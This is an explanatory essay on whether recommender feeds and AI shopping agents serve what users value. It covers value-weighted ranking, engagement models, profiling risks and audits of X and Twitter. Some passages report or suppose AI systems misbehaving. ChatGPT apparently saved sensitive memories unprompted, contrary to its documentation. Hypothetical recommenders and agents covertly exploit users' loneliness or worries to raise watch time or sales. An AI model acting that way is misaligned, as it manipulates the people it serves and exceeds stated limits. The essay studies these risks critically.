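Values are supposed to last much longer than intentions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* bases its weights on a list of 19 values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as principles that guide people across many situations. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other, so caring for others is opposite personal achievement.

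GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user's weights determine how much each value counts towards the ranking. If Jeanne gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post that scores 4 on security ranks equally with one that scores 1 on tradition. The researchers checked the scores against 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the human average, while a typical human labeller was 1.07 points from the average of the others. GPT-4o therefore did about as well as a person, on a task where people disagree quite a lot.

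In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a 57-question survey of their values. The researchers then re-ranked posts from each person's X feed by one of that person's top values and showed the result beside X's original order, without labels. People identified the re-ranked feed 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did so about 90 per cent of the time when the value was caring, but no more often than chance when it was "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

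In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time if they had moved one slider, but only 61.5 per cent if they had moved more. Their feeds were very different from X's. Among people free to adjust all 19 values, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between their feed and X's was 0.06, which means the two feeds put any two posts in the same order only about 53 per cent of the time. X's order gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty, while people's own settings gave the largest boost to posts about the welfare of others.

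The experiments tested only whether people could recognise a feed, so they don't show that X's ranking ignores what people value. Someone could recognise the feed full of posts about caring and still prefer the jokes. The experiments didn't measure whether people liked the feed better or would still be using it a month later. Every post also came from X's "For You" timeline, so engagement ranking had already selected the material.

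The method assumes that people's values are stable enough for them to choose their settings once and leave them for a while. The researchers note that values can shift after major life events, and recommend letting people revisit their settings. They also suggest letting users describe what they want in ordinary sentences, so that they can express conditions that sliders can't, such as wanting to see more about caring, but only in political posts.

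### Inferring value from when people return

Recommenders may also be able to infer what people value without asking them. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) assume that a visit can bring someone back because it left an urge for more, which they call moreishness, or because it was useful. They also assume that the urge fades quickly and the memory of usefulness fades slowly, so the timing of return visits should show which brought the person back. They adapt an economic model in which "System 1" and "System 2", psychologists' terms for fast, impulsive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, compete for control of a visit.

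The rate at which a user returns at time t is

μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−s))]

where the sum runs over all past visits and s is the time of each one. The base rate μ covers visits that have nothing to do with earlier ones. For each past visit, α₁ is the strength of the urge and α₂ the strength of the useful effect, while β₁ and β₂ set how fast each one fades. The urge fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

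This example uses the fading rates from the paper's simulations, 4 and 1, with time measured in days. Suppose a moreish visit has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful visit has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each visit then adds the following to the rate of return, in visits per day.

| Time since the visit | Added by the moreish visit | Added by the useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
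| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Over time, a moreish visit and a useful visit each directly cause an average of α₁ + α₂ extra visits, which is half a visit in both cases. A company that only counted return visits would see no difference between them. The moreish visit does more to prompt a return during the first 11 hours, and the useful one does more after that.

The strength of each effect depends on how well the content of the visit fits one of two hidden profiles, one for what the user finds moreish and one for what they find useful. The method searches for the profiles and fading rates that make the recorded visits most probable, then ranks items by the usefulness profile alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method gives the right answer if three conditions hold. The two fading rates must differ, the user must have seen a wide enough variety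 of content, and what the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds routinely break the last condition because they update after every visit.

The evidence so far comes only from simulated data that the researchers generated with the same model. In these simulations, ranking by the usefulness profile achieved the highest possible usefulness. Ranking by both profiles together, which stood in for engagement, achieved as little as about half that when the profiles conflicted even slightly. The method could not separate the urge from the usefulness when both faded at the same rate. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that much data, although the researchers suggest combining the records of similar users.

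*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports, using data from a real platform, that people come back sooner after longer sessions. The median time to return was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The paper treats this as a step towards better retention, but in Agarwal and colleagues' model, an urge is hardest to rule out when someone returns quickly.

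A person's return to something they deliberately saved looks like better evidence that they value it. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest users who returned sooner to saved items were active on more days in the following month. But keen users may do more of everything, so this doesn't show that returning to saved items caused the extra active days.

Agarwal and colleagues treat a person's tastes and the two fading rates as roughly constant while the data accumulate. They acknowledge that what people find useful can change, and they leave long-term addiction out of their model. This is a serious gap, because a habit can bring someone back for years, and those returns would look like evidence of value if we assume that only useful things have lasting effects.

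### When the question creates the answer

A deeper objection to all these methods is that there may be no preference to find. When Meta interrupts someone to ask whether a video matched their interests, they may have had no opinion until that moment, and form one from whatever is at hand, such as the wording of the question, their mood or the last few seconds of the video. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. If a different question would have produced a different preference, it isn't clear why either should guide the feed for months.

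The value-ranking experiments offer some support for this. People who could adjust all 19 sliders had filled in the values questionnaire earlier in the same session, and the average correlation between their scores and their slider settings was only 0.39. Perhaps neither measured anything very stable, but people may also want different things from a feed than from life in general. For example, someone who cares about personal security might not want to read about burglaries every morning.

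Preferences also vary with the situation. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that the same person may want different answers from a chatbot when casually exploring a subject and when making an important decision. A fixed profile would not capture this. But a preference that depends on the situation can still be real, and a system could in principle learn that someone wants short videos on the bus and documentaries on Sunday. The objection about constructed preferences is more serious because it applies even when the situation stays the same.

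Some tastes seem to last. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Trait, Not State*, studied readers on Glasp, a service for highlighting web pages, where they work. They built a fixed profile from each reader's first six months of highlights and measured how much better it identified that reader's later choices than the profiles of similar readers did. Among 212 readers, this advantage was as large after six to twelve months as in the first month, though the margin of error allows for a loss of about 15 per cent. These readers were unusually committed, and the study could not separate their tastes from what they happened to come across. It also measured what people chose to read, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

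Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more. They concede that nobody can measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean", but argue that inversion, or inferring preferences from behaviour, can be useful without being perfect. Search engines improved when engineers corrected for the extra clicks that top results attract, although the results were still far from reflecting everything a searcher had in mind. An automated pantry that merely treated a person's desire for Doritos as uncertain would be better than one that kept ordering larger bags.

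This reply works well against the complaint that surveys are inaccurate, but it is less convincing if people have no existing preference for a survey to measure. A better reply is that behaviour has the same problem. Far more people hid like counts when Meta made hiding them the default, so the design of a screen can shape a choice just as the wording of a question can shape an answer. Anyone who rejects surveys because they help to create the preferences they record would have to reject clicks as well.

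A designer could still ask people what they want in several ways and on different days, then rank by the answers that stay the same. Bakhshi and colleagues take a related precaution by changing a video's score only when their model is fairly confident. But a feed always has to put something first, so where people have no settled preference, the existing score decides the order. On most large platforms, that score is still mainly predicted engagement.

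## The case against detailed profiles

Some critics think that a psychological profile, a stored description of a person's traits, values, moods or weaknesses, is dangerous even if a company built it to help that person, because the same information could be used to exploit them. For example, an automated pantry that helps its owner eat fewer Doritos has to record that the owner can't resist them, and probably when the craving comes. The pantry could then keep the bags small and order none before a stressful week. But a company that sells Doritos could use the same record to send a discount on the evenings when the owner is likely to crave them.

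1. A model good enough to serve someone's deep preferences also shows what moves them, including their fears and weak moments.
2. Whoever holds the model has interests of their own, which sometimes conflict with that person's.
3. The person can't easily see how the holder is using the model to influence them.
4. So the holder can steer the person's choices without their consent.

The argument against detailed profiles applies whatever the recommender's current objective is, because a company can change that objective within hours. The company might also be sold, or thieves might steal its records.

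Most of the argument can be tested. Researchers can check whether profiles record people's fears and weak moments, and psychologists have run experiments on whether matching a message to someone's psychology makes it more persuasive. A company's sources of income show where its interests conflict with its users', and researchers can check how much users can find out. The conclusion is only that a company could steer people. A separate question, which researchers have studied mainly in simulations, is whether a recommender might learn to change what people want without anyone deciding that it should.

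### What companies store

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that online tracking permanently exposes people's weaknesses. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could tell from teenagers' posts, pictures and activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertising.

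Facebook had to infer those moods, but people often tell a chatbot theirs directly. ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined these notes in records that regular users had requested under European data protection law and donated to research. Of the 80 participants, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

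The researchers searched the user's message for words such as "remember" and "store" to find out whether the user had asked for each memory. They found such a request for only 84 memories, or 4 per cent, and ChatGPT appears to have created the rest unprompted. The search may have missed requests worded differently, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the result substantially. OpenAI's documentation does tell users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

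According to the same documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, such as a name, and 7 per cent contained data in the law's most protected categories, usually health data. Both figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its average agreement with the researchers' labels on a sample was only 74 per cent.

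GPT-4o agreed with the researchers much more often, 93 per cent of the time, about which memories were psychological. It put 52 per cent of all memories in that group. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire, a category that includes everyday preferences and goals, so the group is less intimate than it sounds. About 7 per cent of all memories recorded an emotion. But some memories were very revealing. One noted a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Susser and colleagues worry about banks advertising high-interest loans to financially desperate people, and a note about money problems would help a bank find them.

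A company can also work out things that no memory contains. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot to help write an email requesting sick leave. A language model could infer the person's position at work, relationship with their manager and something about their health, although the person mentioned none of these. The researchers generated such inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and asked the users to judge 215 of them.

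The participants were more curious than upset, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They were generally happy for the chatbot's provider to use the inferences, but much less happy for advertisers or outside apps to use them. People who agree to share their chat history for a study may be unusually relaxed about privacy. Still, the participants seem to have been bothered less by the profile itself than by the idea of someone with other interests using it, which fits poorly with the view that the profile is the problem whoever uses it.

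### Who pays the assistant

Those interests matter more when the software can spend money. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes Dots as personal assistants that "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before anyone asks. For example, a Dot might detect that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and start a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases by a Dot through ChatGPT Wallet.

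Meta launched a rival, Muse, in September 2026. In an essay the month before, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*), which is close to a definition of deep preference modelling. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within about six weeks, and that shopping was its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Muse also maps users' contacts, including people who don't use it, according to internal instructions that journalists reviewed for Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

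A subscription service has to satisfy its users, but a company funded by advertising earns money when advertisers pay to influence them. It can charge more if it knows who is likely to respond and when, so it has a reason to learn more about its users than it needs to give good answers. One critic who spoke to Fortune (2025) feared that chatbots would start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target.

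Meta has different advertising rules for its two assistants. It announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with the earlier one, Meta AI, to personalise advertisements in most countries, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea (MacRumors, 2025). Meta says it excludes conversations about certain topics, including health, religion and politics. For everything else, 9to5Mac noted, users could opt out only by not using Meta's AI products. Meta has promised to keep conversations with the other assistant, Muse, separate from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*).

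That promise doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Meta could keep every conversation away from its advertisers and still earn more when users buy more, or buy from sellers who pay the fee.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's owner takes 3 per cent of each sale, and that a user wants running shoes. There is a 40 per cent chance that the user will approve a $90 pair, which suits them best, and a 20 per cent chance that they will approve a $150 pair with extra cushioning. The owner can expect to earn $1.08 from suggesting the cheaper pair and $0.90 from suggesting the $150 pair, so the owner's interests match the user's. But the profile also records that the user worries about their knees. If a remark about protecting the joints raises the chance of selling the $150 pair to 30 per cent, the owner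 can expect to earn $1.35 from suggesting it. Any chance above 24 per cent would make it the more profitable suggestion.

The example assumes that knowing about the knees makes the user noticeably easier to sell to, and the persuasion experiments test whether this kind of knowledge has that effect. There is no evidence that Muse does anything like this, and Meta has a reason to avoid it, since people who discover they overpaid may stop letting Muse shop for them. However, someone who never saw the $90 pair may not realise they overpaid.

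Subscriptions reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Dots are available to paying subscribers, so OpenAI has less need to earn from sellers. But Monteiro and colleagues note that it has introduced advertisements personalised by the context of a conversation.

### When influence is manipulation

A shop assistant who tells a customer that cushioned shoes are better for bad knees influences the customer, and may be right to do so. Critics who object to the agent's remark therefore need to explain how manipulation differs from ordinary influence.

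Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can weigh, and a coercer removes every acceptable option but one.

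The same test applies to nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick one option. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, since it relies on people not noticing. Susser and colleagues add that this may still be justified if it does enough good. Other philosophers argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because a blatant guilt trip also seems manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who can see the guilt trip can take it into account when deciding.

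Their definition fits a person who schemes, but it is harder to apply to software that nobody told to exploit anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case and describes four marks of manipulation and a difficulty with each.

| Mark | Meaning for an AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people in this way raises the system's reward in training | A system may never act on an incentive, and one without it could manipulate by chance |
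| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | It isn't clear how much the person has to know |
| Harm | The person is worse off than they would have been otherwise | Someone has to decide what "otherwise" means and which changes are bad |

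Carroll and colleagues don't combine these into a single definition, but they think covertness is probably necessary. When people know about an influence, they call it persuasion if those people meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't.

### Three cases

Suppose that on evenings when a user sends no messages, their chance of watching a poker stream to the end rises from 5 to 40 per cent. A recommender that maximises watch time will show them more poker on those evenings. It can do this without modelling loneliness, because the time of day and the lack of messages are enough to predict what the user will watch.

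The influence is covert, since the person may know that the feed is personalised but cannot easily learn that it responds to their lonely evenings. It also exploits a weakness. Intention is the doubtful condition on the hidden-influence account, because the engineers who chose watch time as the objective never decided to target lonely people. Carroll and colleagues mention a looser standard from the philosopher Marcia Baron, which requires only that someone pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. A company that maximises watch time would probably meet that standard if it never looked at what its model had learned, and would certainly meet it if it found the pattern and did nothing about it.

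Of the four marks, the incentive is clear, and the harm is serious if the person goes on to gamble. Carroll and colleagues suggest a possible test for intent, which is whether a system adapts its behaviour to maintain its influence. If the person tired of poker, and the recommender learned from new data to show sad songs that held their attention just as well, it would seem to pass. But almost any recommender that keeps learning from its users would also pass, so the test may not identify the dangerous ones.

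A friend who knows that someone loves sea stories and has had a hard year recommends a novel about a lighthouse keeper. The friend may know more about that person than any feed does, and chose the book with them in mind. The friend would also like someone to talk to about it, which is a small incentive. This isn't manipulation on either account, because the friend is open about the recommendation and exploits nothing. It would be different if a bookshop secretly paid the friend a commission, and the friend brought up expensive books whenever the other person was feeling low.

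Users can set a goal for a recommender, such as learning Spanish, and their feed can then mix in Spanish clips. Carroll and colleagues think people can meaningfully consent to this kind of influence, and give the example of a user asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. A tutoring program, likewise, is useful only if it has an effect on its students.

The accounts are more likely to disagree about the method. The feed might learn that this person gives in when tired, or can't bear to disappoint a cheerful teacher, and time its clips accordingly. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards ends they chose, because it damages how they decide. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone, and who is happy but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed them. *Autonomy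 and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues instead that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it by experiment.

Carroll and colleagues think much depends on whether agreeing to a goal also means agreeing to the methods, and they leave open how much a person must understand. Explaining the feed's methods in advance and letting the user rule some out could avoid most of the problem. Carroll and colleagues also consider asking afterwards whether the user approves of the change, but this is a weaker safeguard because the influence may have altered how the user judges it.

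A friend can know a great deal about someone without doing harm, and becomes a threat only if they secretly take a commission. This is the hardest case for the view that detailed knowledge is dangerous in itself. It suggests that the danger comes mainly from conflicts of interest and concealment, and that a detailed profile makes both worse.

### Advisers and their duties

Defenders of detailed profiles can build on the friend's example by pointing out that every useful adviser knows the client. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient drinks may prescribe the wrong drug. A financial adviser who knows that a client panics when markets fall can suggest investments the client will be able to hold on to. Gârbacea argues that good legal and financial guidance has to account for a person's risk tolerance, and that doctors' explanations have to suit the patient's literacy and culture. Gârbacea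 accepts that personalised language models bring a risk of psychological manipulation, but thinks it is manageable if the models adapt to each person only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

The critics' best answer is that people trust advisers with their secrets partly because advisers owe them legal duties, not only because the advice is better. In many countries, lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests before their own. They generally have to avoid conflicts of interest, or disclose them and get the client's consent. Doctors have similar duties, including confidentiality. These duties exist partly because the client has to reveal so much. The comparison with advisers therefore supports detailed profiles only if the companies that hold them accept comparable duties.

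Some legal scholars have proposed such a duty, under the name "information fiduciaries". The owner of a shopping agent would have to refuse a seller's fee or tell the user about it, and could not let the fee affect which shoes the agent suggested. The duty would also forbid using a note about someone's money problems to sell them a loan that was bad for them.

Loyalty is harder to define for a feed. A lawyer can ask what the client wants and argue with them about it, while a recommender has to choose the next video in a fraction of a second. If someone says they want documentaries but watches crime shows every night, the company could claim to be loyal whichever it recommended. If it earned money from viewing time, it would have an obvious reason to decide that loyalty meant crime shows. The duty would be clearest for purchases, where overpaying is against the user's interests, and vaguest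 for entertainment.

A breach by a recommender is also harder to detect than one by a human adviser. A platform can try out slightly different wordings on millions of users to find which one gets the most agreement, which a doctor can't do with patients. A patient can also get a second opinion from another doctor, whereas a user rarely knows what a different feed would have shown them. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that even the firms using this kind of targeting may be unable to monitor all their messages, because they produce so many versions.

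A fiduciary duty could reduce the conflict of interest, but the profile would still reveal what moves a person, and the influence would still be hard to see. The duty also wouldn't bind a thief who copied the profile. For these reasons, Susser and colleagues argue that companies should also collect less data. The drawback is that a pantry with no record that its owner finds Doritos hard to resist would go back to ordering larger bags.

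## Does engagement diverge from what people value?

People keep coming back to both calculus tutorials and Doritos, so how much someone consumes doesn't show whether they are glad of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically and predicts when a feed that maximises the time people spend on it also serves them well. Other researchers have studied real feeds and the time people spend on their phones, looking for a gap between what people consume and what they value.

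### Chips and salad

When a party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips and the host refills it, the guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping the host will put the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely guessed that the guest wanted more. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the guest as two selves. The impulsive self takes the next chip because it is there, and the reflective self enjoys or regrets having eaten it. They count only the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

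On a feed, items arrive one at a time, and three numbers describe them.

- Value, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while that self still wants to be there.
- Span, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Moreishness, p, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The user then goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

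Each item also costs the user W, the worth of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants to be there for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that it wants to leave, but it can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gains v − W on each wanted item and loses W on each unwanted one, so

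expected time = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, it stays away, and time on the app falls to zero.

Here are two feeds with invented numbers, taking W as 1.

| | Salad feed | Chips feed |
|---|---|---|
| Value (v) | 3 | 3 |
| Span (q) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
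| Wanted items | 10 | 5 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 9 |
| Expected time | 11 items | 14 items |
| Expected utility | 19 | 1 |

A company that could see only session length would choose the chips feed, even if it cared only about its users' happiness, as long as it believed that longer sessions meant happier users. Return visits might not reveal the mistake either. The user keeps opening the app because a visit to the chips feed is still better than staying away, if only barely.

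If the company makes the chips feed slightly more moreish, sessions get longer still. At p = 0.909 they average 15 items, and the user's utility is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a social network heavily and then suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

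Moreishness can go along with value, because a gripping story may be hard to put down for the same reasons that make it good. Suppose the span is 0.8, and the value of an item rises from 2 to 7 as its moreishness rises from 0 to 1. The user does best at a moreishness of 0.8, where sessions average 9 items and utility is 21, compared with a utility of 5 if nothing were moreish. But a company maximising time would raise moreishness to about 0.97, where sessions average 34 items and the user's utility is zero.

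Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed that maximises time spent is worse for the user than another available feed, it must be more moreish (more tempting to keep consuming) than the best feed, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. An example of longer span and lower value is a long series of instructional videos that teaches what one short video could have taught.

Maximising time comes close to maximising utility when no feed on offer is very moreish and all of them have roughly the same value. If moreishness never exceeds α, and every value is within β of some figure v₀, the user loses at most

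2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the expected time on the feed that is best for them. With α and β both 0.1, v₀ at 3 and T at 10, the loss is at most 2.3, on a feed worth about 20.

A design feature can help users on one feed and slightly harm users on another. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder to take a break, which has no value, doesn't tempt the user to continue and doesn't change how much more content the user wants. On the chips feed, the reminders cut the average session from 14 items to just under 10 and raise utility from 1 to about 5. On the salad feed, they lengthen the session by about one item and lower utility from 19 to 18.

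A company can't observe p, q or v directly, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small surveys to find out which kind of feed it has. If it asked people how satisfied they were after each session, reported satisfaction would rise with session length on this salad feed but eventually fall on the chips feed. The company could also ask how long people had meant to stay. However, it shouldn't aim only to minimise regretted time, since that would also fall if people stopped using the app.

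Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the feed doesn't adapt during a session and that users can predict how worthwhile a visit will be. It also doesn't show whether real feeds are closer to chips or salad. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that they drift towards chips, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones, so a recommender trained to predict behaviour learns them best. This is plausible but needs testing on real feeds.

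### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, ran such a test on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed, as a reverse-chronological feed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users about every tweet, including what emotions it expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

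The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the reverse-chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile towards their authors' political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Readers felt more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness, which rose by 0.12 SD. The researchers had expected engagement ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that people return to services that cheer them up.

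Overall, people very slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, so this audit should not be cited as evidence that they disliked their feeds. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but the extra time seems to have come with little improvement in how much they wanted the tweets. However, the reverse-chronological feed was a demanding comparison, because users had chosen the accounts in it themselves.

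For political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest ones. Embarrassment about enjoying political fights probably doesn't explain this result. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by people's answers, the new order had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. People trying to look fair-minded would probably have rejected hostile tweets from both sides.

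The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets per person, and engagement ranking had already picked half of them. Answering the same questions about so many tweets may also have tired participants. They were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, against 43 per cent). The audit could also have understated the effect of engagement ranking, since the ranking influenced the reverse-chronological feed too. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and writers learn what kind of tweet does well.

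### Values and replies on X

A person might want to see a post that doesn't reflect anything they care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, therefore compared the posts that X promotes with people's lasting values. They used the same 19 values as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which several of them had also worked on.

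In September and October 2024, researchers surveyed 715 American X users about their values and collected each person's "For You" feed, along with recent posts from the accounts that person followed. A language model scored the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed, and correlated these estimates with each person's priorities. A correlation of 1 would mean that X promoted values in exactly the order the person ranked them, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

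The accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values X promoted correlated negatively with people's own (−0.150). X gave the largest boosts to posts about following rules, the security of society and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and being dependable. Users seemed mostly unaware of this, since their guesses about what X promoted correlated slightly positively with their values.

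The fit was worse for Democrats than for Republicans. To find out why, Epstein and colleagues recorded what people liked, reposted and replied to over the following 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

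People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of these reactions, yet X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats were replying to posts they objected to, and that X showed them more such posts as a result.

*How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Stanford's account of the study, makes the stronger claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that, because likes and reposts made up over 90 per cent of the engagement and both correlated positively with people's values. The mismatch appears in one rare reaction that X weighted heavily.

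The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, so if 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the explanation rests on about 65 replies, split between Democrats and Republicans. Epstein and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but that it still needs a causal test. The broader finding is firmer, but a correlation of −0.150 is weak. When they repeated the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037).

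A person who values tolerance might reply angrily to a bigoted post because of that value, and on reflection be glad they did. Unlike the guest who can't stop eating chips, this person has one consistent set of preferences, and X has mistaken their objection for a request for more such posts. This kind of error should be easier to fix, because X can change how it counts replies without working out what people want on reflection.

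X appears to have done so. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. The month before, X had multiplied the predicted chance of a reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

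It isn't clear how X measured ragebait, and data from 2024 can't show whether the change worked. But if Bier is right that most of the ragebait disappeared after X changed how it treated replies, the episode strongly supports the explanation that Epstein and colleagues could only suggest. X has apparently continued in the same direction. Mick reports that X's December 2026 code labels posts that fish for replies, and that, according to X's notes, these posts get no credit for predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is active.

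### What people would put in a feed

Both studies of X asked people to judge posts or values. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked young adults to choose between kinds of news, where more of one meant less of another.

In one study, American social media users aged 18 to 24 spent one minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts, reacting as they normally would. Half the posts came from reliable or non-political sources, and half from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to the reliable or non-political sources, but they had not engaged with those sources any more than with the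 others.

Kim and colleagues excluded anyone who showed no gap between coins and behaviour, so these 20 people can't show how common the gap is. The recruitment figures are more informative. Only four of the 38 people whose answers the researchers checked showed no gap. But the definition of a gap was generous, covering anyone who reacted to a low-quality post in the mock feed and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. Ten coins spread over eight posts is little more than one each, so a person with no strong preference could easily qualify. The researchers also told people to react instinctively, against a visible timer, which made a difference between impulse and judgement more likely.

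In the second part of the study, each of the 20 participants chose an imaginary social media user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did.

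Kim and colleagues used imaginary people partly to reduce the pressure on participants to make themselves look good. But people may choose things for others that they would skip themselves. For example, someone might pick a fact-checking article for the young conservative but watch a celebrity feud themselves. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, so a personalised feed might have come closer to what participants wanted.

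*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a better test, which gave people real recommendations and asked them how they felt afterwards. One recommender was built to predict what people actually wanted, and another to predict what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first recommender's suggestions and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

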